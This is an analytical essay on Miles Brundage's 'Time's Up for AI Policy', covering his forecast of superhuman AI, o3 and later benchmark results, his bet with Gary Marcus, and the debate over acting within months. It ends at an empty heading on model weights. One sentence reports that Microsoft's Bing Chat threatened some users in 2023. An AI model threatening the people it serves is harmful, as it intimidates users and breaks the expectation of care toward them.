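# Miles Brundage's "Time's Up for AI Policy": its forecast, its demands and how they have held up

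## The post, its author and the moment it appeared

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published *Time's Up for AI Policy* on his Substack newsletter on 20 December 2024, eight weeks after he left OpenAI. He predicts that AI better than people at nearly all kinds of mental work is "almost certain" to be in use within a few years. He argues that decisions over the next few months will shape how governments handle such AI, so anyone who can help should start at once. He sets a deadline of the end of 2025 for comprehensive AI regulation in the United States and several other reforms. The post is well under 2,000 words and contains no measurements of what AI systems can do. Brundage relies instead on a plain account of how the systems came about, links to videos and longer reading, and his standing as a former insider.

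### Six years at OpenAI

Brundage came to AI from science policy. His personal website lists two years at ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, a fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2016 to 2018, and a doctorate from Arizona State University in the human and social dimensions of science and technology. He joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist on its policy team, became Head of Policy Research, and ended as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the company's executives and board. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". His teams started the company's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and drove the work on its first system cards, the documents in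 which OpenAI describes a model's tests and risks.

Brundage announced his departure on 23 October 2024 and explained it in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. The company's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, though he thought some limits reasonable and had helped to write them. He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen that way, because he thought people rightly distrusted policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Another reason was that he had already told OpenAI's leaders a fair amount about what he thought the company needed to do. His job title referred to readiness, by which he meant the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and for general benefit. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He added that OpenAI's leadership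 would not dispute this, and that being unready now was different from being off track to become ready in time.

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as he left and spread its members among other teams. Some observers speculated that there was more friction than he let on. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, noted that the company had narrowed Brundage's job over the years, and wondered whether losing his economics researchers to a new chief economist had prompted him to leave. The newsletter Obsolete, in *End of an Era*, noted that he resigned while OpenAI was reportedly trying to restructure as a for-profit corporation. Brundage thanked Sam Altman, the chief executive, for comments on a draft of the departure essay, and OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his next venture. He had not decided whether to accept,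 because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. He has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that advocates independent safety audits of AI companies, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

Brundage's October 2024 essay explains why he wrote *Time's Up for AI Policy* that December. He had once advised effective altruists, members of a movement with a strong interest in AI timelines (estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a given level of ability), that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their time, because he thought most good policies were worth having on any timeline. He had since changed his mind, having concluded that most policymakers do not act until they believe a matter is urgent. His example was the repeated warnings about pandemics before COVID. He also thought that people dismiss talk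 of urgency as hype when it comes from industry, so he left OpenAI partly to have his warnings taken seriously. He also called quantitative evaluations of AI, and extrapolations from them, critical to making the case truthfully and persuasively. *Time's Up for AI Policy* contains neither, so it falls short of that standard.

### Knobs, weights and reasoning models

The post explains the technology to people outside the field. A language model is a large neural network, which Brundage describes as "basically just a bunch of numbers that serve as 'knobs' to fiddle with". Training means turning the knobs a little each time the network gets something right or wrong.

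Training begins with text from the internet. At each point, the network predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters very slightly to make that token more probable. After what Brundage calls "zillions" of these corrections, the model writes fluently. It has also learned grammar, facts, style and some capacity for reasoning, because these help it predict the next token.

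Developers then have the model attempt real tasks. People, or increasingly other AI models, score the attempts, and developers use the scores to adjust the model further. When answers are easy to check, a program can do the scoring. The model tries a mathematics problem many times, the program marks each attempt 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the successful lines of working more likely. This trial and error is called reinforcement learning. Brundage draws a very broad conclusion from it, that with enough trial and error AI can outperform people at "any well-defined task". The scope of that claim depends heavily on what counts as "well-defined", because a program can mark a sum or test a piece of code, but there is no agreed set of correct answers for a peace negotiation. Brundage grants that some problems may be easier than others to set up for this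 kind of training, but adds that "nothing doable on a computer is safe".

Model weights are the numbers a model ends up with after training, stored in a file. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. They take up about 350 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's consent, which is why Brundage worries about theft.

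A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length, writing out intermediate steps, before it answers. It can use more computing power on harder questions, which tends to improve its answers. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024, and o3 was the successor. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credit the technique with particularly large gains over the following year in mathematics, software engineering and science. They also found that using more computing power in the initial training still helped.

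### The week of o3

In the autumn of 2024 many people in AI were talking about a slowdown. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, recalls that only a month before OpenAI's o3 model appeared, people were speculating that the scaling laws were failing. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves predictably with its size, data and computing power. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, and its results on one prominent test were good enough that some people asked whether AGI had arrived. François Chollet, who created the test, said no, though he called the model's abilities "new territory".

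Brundage wrote the same day that the announcement "makes clear" that superhuman coding and mathematics were coming much sooner than many had expected. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could check this, because the company opened o3 only to safety researchers who applied for access. It gave no date for a public release.

Others shared his reaction. Three days later, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable*, on the legal site Lawfare, that AGI's arrival was no longer in doubt and that the open question was whether society would be ready for it. The political outlook was much less promising. On 3 December, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) had reviewed two years of work by organisations concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. He judged that the political opening ChatGPT had given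 them was probably too small for their ambitions. Brundage was therefore making large demands of governments soon after Leicht had concluded that they would do rather little.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China all to pass or revise laws on frontier AI during 2025. He also saw a problem with these laws, which o3 made worse. Their drafters mostly assumed that progress comes from ever larger initial training, while the companies were turning to having models reason when they answer.

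### The argument, step by step

Stripped of its links and asides, Brundage's case runs as follows.

1. Companies will almost certainly build and deploy AI that exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain within the next few years.
2. The evidence for this is public. People at frontier AI companies are confident because they live with the technology every day, and they have no secret insight.
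3. Policy decisions in the next few months will shape how governments and companies handle that AI, so people who can improve those decisions should act now and not plan for influence several years away.
4. Security comes first, because nobody can govern a technology whose weights leak or fall to thieves.
5. By the end of 2025 at the latest, the United States needs comprehensive AI regulation and a government with far more AI expertise. Companies need much better safety culture and processes, and countries need to have made significant progress in talks on rules for military AI.

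The forecast is stricter than OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers only "most economically valuable work". Brundage states his prediction without using the term AGI. He had complained in October that people read too much into the term and treat it as a line that a system either has or has not crossed.

Brundage argues that scaling up neural networks has worked far better than most people expected, and that the next improvements need hard work but no new paradigm. The improvements he lists are much more reinforcement learning, models that operate computers, bigger data centres, and AI that does part of the research on AI. He also claims that there will be enough ideas, chips and energy, barring a war or a government crackdown. He mostly states this without arguing for it, though he does say that the incoming administration and Congress seemed set to supply the energy.

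Brundage says the evidence is public, but he also asks readers to take his word. He observes that company chiefs as well as researchers expect the pace to continue, acknowledges that some readers will call this hype, and answers "please, please trust me — it's not". Readers would not need to trust him if all the evidence were public. He may be right that daily exposure teaches insiders something that outsiders miss. But in October he had admitted that he did not know exactly why people in industry find rapid progress easier to believe in, given how small the gap was between what the labs had and what the public could use. In the same essay, he had written that it is hard to be impartial about a company while working in it. Shared enthusiasm would also explain the insiders' confidence, a possibility he does not address in December.

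For the importance of the next few months his support is a list of four coming events:

- the first acts of the Trump administration, which was to take office in January 2025;
- the first acts of the new Congress;
- the AI bill that the British government had promised;
- the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a document to tell developers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

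All four were real occasions for making policy, and nearly everything was still undecided on the American side. In *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, written before the inauguration, Brundage said the new government had not yet articulated its plans for AI, and he expected it to repeal or amend President Biden's executive order on AI. The schedule is evidence that decisions were coming, but not that they would be hard to reverse, and Brundage gives no separate argument that they would be.

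Brundage argues briefly for security in the fourth step, but he gives no argument for the individual items on the end-of-2025 list or for the date, and he says he does not have "the perfect blueprint". A reader could therefore accept the whole forecast and still want a different list. He thinks the time for general study of the immediate steps has passed, and sees no room for "100 more blue-ribbon commissions" or thousands of further papers. He wants fundamental thinking to continue, but only about the period after superhuman AI exists. When he returned to the essay in 2026, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he treated some parts as more central than others, quoting the forecast, the call to act within months and the demand for American regulation.

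### "Feeling the AGI"

Brundage concedes near the start that he has no "airtight argument". He thinks it is difficult to prove or disprove any of his conclusions, and he expects people to keep debating them even after superhuman AI exists. He says he aims instead to offer a "starter kit" for what some people call "feeling the AGI".

The phrase was already in use around OpenAI. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's team on controlling superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, he told its staff to "learn to feel the AGI" (Fortune, 2024). The phrase has no settled meaning. One forum user who liked it and had applied it to friends could not define it, and asked for help in *What is the best / most proper definition of "Feeling the AGI" there is?* One reply associates it with drawing sensible conclusions about how AGI would change the world, well beyond a better chatbot and some lost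 call-centre jobs.

Brundage's own definition has three parts:

- refusing to forget how "wild" it is that AI can do what it already does;
- recognising that there is much further to go, with no obvious ceiling at the human level;
- accepting a moral obligation to do what one can to make AGI turn out well.

Brundage spends the essay on AI's present abilities and the lack of a limit on its future ones, and says that the obligation "follows naturally" once a reader accepts both. It doesn't follow that directly, because someone can find AI astonishing, expect it to far surpass people, and still conclude that ordinary citizens can't affect the result, or that a company should build it faster. Brundage acknowledges that what a person can do depends on their circumstances, and he links to career advice for those who want to work on policy. He recommends that readers who are not yet convinced about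 the technology use AI systems regularly, particularly on really hard questions, and watch how the answers change.

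## The forecast of superhuman AI within a few years

Brundage considers it "almost certain" that "in the next few years" companies will build and deploy AI that "exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain". The post's subtitle omits "cognitive", which would extend the forecast to physical work such as plumbing and surgery. The body of the post is about work that people do on computers, so it is fairer to test the narrower version.

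Even that version is imprecise. "Human performance" could mean the average adult, a competent professional or the best person alive, and a system that beats most adults at law may still be useless to a law firm. Brundage doesn't list the domains, so people could disagree about whether a system that is brilliant at algebra and poor at editing meets the forecast. "Deployed" is a stricter condition than "built". When he wrote, o3 existed but OpenAI had not released it. He was more precise about the date in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual round-up of forecasts, quotes him as expecting, "very roughly", something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, though "most respects" is a lower bar than "nearly every" domain. The nearest thing to a number for "almost certain" comes from the stakes he accepted in a bet with Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic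 of generative AI.

### o3 and the run of results in mathematics

Brundage's freshest evidence was o3, for which OpenAI reported these results.

| Test | Content | o3's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | Programming contests | Rating of 2,727 | 2,469 for the median gold medallist at the school informatics olympiad |
| SWE-bench | Repairs to real software | 71.7% | A record at the time |
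| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 87.7% | 78% for o1 |
| FrontierMath | Unpublished problems, some at research level | 25.2% | 2% for earlier models |
| ARC-AGI | Abstract visual puzzles | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | The higher score broke the contest's limit on computing |

The ARC-AGI figures call for some caution, because the higher one cost thousands of dollars per puzzle and OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the test's public practice set. The FrontierMath result is harder to dismiss. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, had expected a score of 25% at the end of 2025, a year later than o3 reached it. A program can check the answers on all five tests, so the results are good evidence for what Brundage wrote about coding and mathematics, but much weaker evidence about the legal and medical reasoning he mentions in the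 same sentence.

On mathematics he turned out to be right, and sooner than almost anybody expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts alongside other people's. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch had meanwhile added a harder level, Tier 4, planned so that a team of up to three mathematicians would spend six weeks on each problem. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 opened in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

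On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. The Lean community has verified the proof, which is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The night before, someone at dinner had asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In December 2024, the month of Brundage's post, more than 1,000 published AI researchers had answered a similar question. Todd gives their median estimate for AI solving a problem of this rank as about 2054.

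### Well-defined tasks and messy work

Results in mathematics fit Brundage's claim about "any well-defined task" very well. Extending that claim to nearly every cognitive domain is harder to justify, because much paid work has no agreed score to train on. Kannegieter (2024) had already raised this objection in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on Lawfare in August 2024. He was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, who had argued that AGI would arrive by 2027. Kannegieter pointed out that most tasks in the world, unlike a game of Go, do not end in a clear win or loss.

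Brundage's answer, that "nothing doable on a computer is safe", may prove right, but the difference between the two kinds of work has been large so far, even within programming. Forecasters often measure AI by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that at the end of 2026, on software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, the horizon will be years to decades at a 50% success rate and hours or days at 90%.

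Outside programming, researchers have had to improvise experiments. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) surveys several that put AI in charge of simulated vending machines, live events, and a real café and shop with staff and suppliers. The presenter counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

As of December 2026, two more systematic tests count against AI having surpassed humans in "nearly every" domain. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and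 about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, but the best model still falls short of human professionals on most projects.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models relied on existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. This matters for Brundage's argument because developers increasingly use AI to score AI output on tasks that a program can't score. Two of the Claude models matched a contractor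 at analysing a data centre.

An earlier piece, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, reported a similar result. An Epoch researcher asked Claude Code to replicate an interactive web page for an economic model, and the page it produced worked but was full of factual errors. He put the chance of AI doing the task properly on the first try at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. The forecast that AI would be better than humans in nearly every domain has therefore not come true yet, but it would be rash to call it wrong given how fast scores on the Remote Labor Index are rising.

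### The four drivers

Brundage expected his four drivers (reinforcement learning, computer-using agents, data centres and automated AI research) to show results within "months to a small number of years at the very most", but didn't estimate how much each would add.

Reinforcement learning has continued to produce gains. In March 2025, Todd made a similar list (initial training, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and better software around agents), and found in October 2026 that all four were still working.

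In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked the predictions in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent within a year. It found that general-purpose agents had struggled to find users in 2025, while coding agents had taken off. Progress then sped up, and in April 2026 AI reached a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability, which most forecasters on the panel Todd belongs to had expected by the end of the year.

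The record on data centres is less clear. Computing power grew roughly as *AI 2027* had predicted, but in early 2026 AI Futures Project thought that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. It was very unsure, because companies rarely disclose the size of their training runs.

AI that speeds up AI research is the most important of the four, because it would speed up the other three. It was also the furthest behind schedule at the start of 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had found in a randomised trial that experienced open-source programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. In a later survey of Anthropic's staff, the median respondent reported coding twice as fast. AI Futures Project took this to mean a much smaller gain for research as a whole, where computing power is a bottleneck.

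The evidence from late 2026 conflicts. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In November, however, METR reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. METR based the calculation on figures from OpenAI, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code.

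These findings come from different companies and could both be right. METR's finding is about the speed of improvement and doesn't establish the cause, which could be AI systems doing research or human researchers with a good idea. DeepMind's own position has also shifted. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Brundage's fourth driver looks more likely than it did a year ago, but nobody has shown how large it is.

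### Chips, energy and the missing item

Brundage was also confident that AI companies would not run out of ideas, chips or energy. Two years later, no such shortage has stopped them. Their revenue has helped. Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, while expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

Brundage's list omits data, which was one of Kannegieter's main bottlenecks. Kannegieter cited estimates that high-quality public text could run out around 2028, and added that much expertise has never been written down. He didn't think synthetic data was an easy solution, because nobody knows how to make it representative of the world. Reinforcement learning solves part of this problem. A model that attempts a mathematics problem a thousand times produces its own training material, and a program can check the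 answers. Kannegieter's objection still applies to undocumented expertise such as the judgement of a good editor or negotiator.

Kannegieter also argued that language models can't reason. His evidence included the ARC puzzles, on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 against a human average of 84%. Five months later o3 had passed the human average, at great expense, and after the Riemann proof his argument is no longer a serious objection to the forecast. The last bottleneck he named was hallucination, in which models produce plausible falsehoods. A research assistant that invents even a small share of its findings, and then builds on them, soon becomes useless. He thought all these obstacles were temporary, but that overcoming them would take new tools and perhaps a decade longer than Aschenbrenner allowed.

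### How far to trust the insiders

Brundage urged readers to believe that company leaders were not engaging in hype. The obvious objection is that these leaders profit from being believed. Kannegieter raised the same objection about Aschenbrenner, who was raising an investment fund based on his thesis, and about laboratories that publish research with fundraising in mind.

Some forecasts of rapid AI progress already look wrong. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as false. Brundage himself feared that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage, would arrive that year, which the same round-up grades as probably false. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* records that Anthropic officially expects "powerful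 AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027, so very little time remains for that forecast to come true.

Yet Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. Developments they expected in six months took six to 18. They were closer to the truth than the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, who underestimated AI badly. The round-up of 2025, however, concluded overall that most forecasts had overestimated AI. The two findings probably differ because the round-up collects striking predictions by individuals, while Todd relies more on panels that answered set questions. People who expect little seldom make striking predictions, as the round-up's author acknowledges.

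Trusting the insiders, while allowing for delay, was therefore a better policy than dismissing them. If Brundage's date slipped by the same ratio, his three years would become three to nine, which puts superhuman AI between the end of 2027 and the end of 2033. A ratio found over months may not hold over years. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030.

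### The bet with Gary Marcus

On 30 December 2024 Brundage put money on his view. The terms, in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, of which AI must be able to do eight by the end of 2027:

- Four that one might expect of ordinary adults: follow an unseen film and summarise it without inventing anything; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries free of fabrications; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
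- Two at the level of human experts: write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- Four at the limit of what the best people can do: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

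They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robotics. A single system does not have to do every task, but ten separate systems built for ten tasks would not count.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Both have promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so they are staking only the choice of charity. With *p* as the probability that Brundage wins, he breaks even when 2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 20/22, or about 91%. He should accept only if he is at least that confident, and 91% is a reasonable figure to put on "almost certain". The odds are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because he could accept them if he put his own chances anywhere above 9%, and the terms include a note against inferring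 his beliefs from them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who gave the stakes as $19,000 against $1,000, thought Brundage had offered more generous odds than he needed to. He argued that fair odds should fall between the two sides' beliefs, though he granted that lopsided odds send a strong message. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Brundage a 17% chance in January 2025, far below his own 91%. That was before nearly all of AI's achievements in mathematics. On a related question, forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of achieving more than two of the bet's tasks before 2030, so they were not generally sceptical about the tasks.

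Brundage wins if AI completes eight of the ten tasks, so even if it completes all six everyday and expert tasks, he still needs two of the hardest four. Of those four, AI is probably most likely to manage the conversion of written proofs into formal ones. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the original task was framed, the two bettors made it easier. AI must now correctly convert all of 20 papers from different fields, which rest on mathematics that formal libraries already contain. Claude's Riemann proof shows that it can write formal mathematics on an enormous scale, though translating other people's papers is a somewhat different task. By August 2026, Litt had conceded a bet of his own, made in 2025, that AI would not soon write a paper worthy of a leading journal, as Be Giant reported in *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

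The discovery task will be more contentious. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work over months and that current AI could not have done it alone. If Marcus is right, the proof fails the condition of little or no human involvement. Alpöge himself, quoted by Mowshowitz, says Claude far outpaced him towards the end. There will be other candidates, since by Todd's count AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. The judges would still have to decide whether a theorem counts as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery.

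Books and screenplays look further off. One test in *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check on ten forecasts, was whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as an admired human-made one. The author consulted two AI models, and both answered that it clearly could not yet. This is only indirect evidence about novels, but they also require sustaining quality at length.

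Much of the difficulty of the easier tasks lies in doing them "reliably". AI can often complete enormous programming jobs, but Redwood Research forecast 90% reliability only on tasks that would take a programmer hours or days, and 10,000 bug-free lines would take much longer. The obituaries, legal briefs and film summaries must contain nothing invented, so one false date or imaginary precedent can spoil an otherwise excellent piece. *2025 in AI predictions* allowed that AI could perhaps already pass the task on novels at the end of 2025. It also graded as correct Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by then.

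Marcus has given AI much less credit. In September 2026 he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks solved "still looks to be approximately zero", and that machines still make things up, which people mostly don't. His count covers the video games too. He made it before the Riemann proof, and he is a party to the bet, which will be decided by a panel that he and Brundage must agree on. The panel may credit AI with a task that nobody has tried if it thinks the task feasible with around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. It can also take months to decide, so the verdict may not come until well into 2028.

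## The case for acting within months and securing model weights first

Brundage rejects the option of studying superhuman AI for two years and legislating in the third. Governments could do this even if superhuman AI is only a few years away, so his argument needs three premises, which he mostly leaves unstated: policy takes time, early decisions persist, and action after superhuman AI exists may come too late.

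Brundage defended acting quickly more fully in his October 2024 essay on leaving OpenAI. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years at most, which he thought left little time to set up entirely new institutions. He was therefore particularly interested in using existing legal powers and implementing the EU's AI Act. This is a good reason to hurry, but it is hard to reconcile with his demand two months later for comprehensive American regulation within a year, which would have needed a new law.

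The evidence that early decisions persist is mixed. Brundage wrote in October that the behaviour of OpenAI's staff could create "path dependencies" in the company's culture, which is plausible. Governments can reverse decisions more easily. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The worry about acting too late is most convincing for the theft of model weights, because nobody can undo the theft by getting the file back.

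### Research for later, action for now

Brundage wants to take the immediate steps without waiting for "10,000 more papers" and to reserve research for the later stages. That makes sense for some of his proposals. In October he had written that certain good ideas lacked only awareness or political will. His examples were funding the US AI Safety Institute and funding the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees exports of advanced chips, so that somebody in government would know where the chips went.

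In the same essay, however, Brundage called many policy ideas bad or too vague to judge, and thought that frontier safety and security would need creative solutions. By December, security was at the top of his list of things to get on with. Three months later, he explained that chips could not yet protect a full-sized model in the way he wanted. Some of the 10,000 papers would therefore have to be about security, his first priority.

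The urgency also has a political purpose, because Brundage had concluded by his October essay that most policymakers won't act without it. He doesn't repeat this in December, but it affects how much depends on his forecast. If superhuman AI arrives later than he predicts, a policy that is good on any timeline still won't have been a mistake, but the people who used the forecast to argue for it would lose credibility.

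Leicht had described that danger shortly before Brundage's post appeared. Advocates of strict rules have to describe the risk vividly, and busy politicians remember the description but forget the caveats. His example is warnings about AI-assisted work on pathogens, which left some politicians with a greater sense of urgency than the evidence later supported, and the advocates lost credibility. He also noted that rules against future dangers are unpopular because they impose burdens immediately and bring benefits much later.

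Leicht would have put the effort into bodies like the AI Safety Institutes, which meet less resistance and can build expertise for the next political opportunity. He admitted that his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller disasters to alert people first. He and Brundage both want a well-supported US institute, so they disagree mainly about binding regulation.

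Zvi Mowshowitz conditionally supported Brundage's post. He wrote that if time is as short as Brundage thinks, governments need to put policies in place in 2025, because later ones may not matter and early decisions will probably lock in a path. Even with somewhat more time, he argued, they should start building their own capacity now.

*The Game Board has been Flipped*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, takes a similar view of the timing, based on developments including reasoning models, the Trump presidency and huge spending on datacentres. Its author was less hopeful about legislation and thought a national version of SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill, had become less likely to work.

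### Acting on a disputed forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, reject drastic measures based on forecasts like Brundage's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades, because firms and institutions adapt slowly however fast the models improve. They also argue that nobody can put a well-grounded probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is neither a set of similar past events to count, as there is for car accidents, nor a precise model for calculating the odds, as there is for poker. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

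Narayanan and Kapoor do favour preparation. They recommend "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. These include more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Brundage also wants more expertise in government.

The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years, replied that great uncertainty about a risk is no reason to act as if it were zero. Its main example is COVID. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between "growthers", who extrapolated from the virus's spread in Wuhan and turned out to be right, and "base-raters", who thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast. The project notes that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, with the middle half of Metaculus estimates for one before 2050 running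 from 16% to 40%. It adds that even a crisis 25 or more years away can justify early steps, and cites antibiotic resistance as a problem people now wish earlier generations had taken seriously.

This is a good answer to anyone who would do nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor would do a fair amount. One pandemic also can't show how often alarms come true, and the project itself mentions a false alarm, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. Its opponents mostly object to basing restrictive measures on a disputed forecast, and its reply leaves open whether such a forecast can justify them.

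Waiting for better evidence has problems of its own. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. A technology can also look safe until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

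Casper and colleagues also recall that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. This shows such calls can be insincere, but there was already strong evidence against smoking by the mid-1960s, and the evidence on superhuman AI is much thinner. Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that uncover information, and set out 15 such objectives. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose earlier book they criticise, also want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails. Both groups' arguments support early action, but of a milder kind than Brundage's comprehensive regulation.

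### How much confidence haste requires

Part of Brundage's programme would be justified even if his forecast were less than "almost certain". *The Game Board has been Flipped* argues that even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could make preparing for it a top priority, because that scenario comes first and preparing for it often takes little away from preparing for later ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a modest measure, such as hiring AI experts into government, costs 1 unit and averts 10 units of damage if superhuman AI arrives early. A drastic measure, such as licensing every large training run, costs 8 and averts 20. If superhuman AI arrives late, acting early brings no benefit, because there would have been time to act later. If the chance of an early arrival is *p*, the expected net benefit is 10*p* − 1 for the modest measure and 20*p* − 8 for the drastic one.

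| Chance of early arrival | Modest measure | Drastic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −7 |
| 30% | +2 | −2 |
| 90% | +8 | +10 |

The modest measure is worth taking once the chance exceeds 10%, and the drastic one once it exceeds 40%. A government that can choose only one should prefer the drastic measure only if the chance exceeds 70%. A moderate probability therefore justifies acting now, but drastic action requires something closer to Brundage's confidence.

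As Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, nobody knows *p*, or the costs and benefits. But the modest measure can be worthwhile even if the estimates are far off. A forecast of 30% could be almost three times too high and the measure would still be justified. Funding the AI Safety Institute and the export control office is probably such a measure. Comprehensive regulation and a national programme to build secure datacentres are harder to justify on a 30% chance, unless they bring other benefits.

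### Why weights come first

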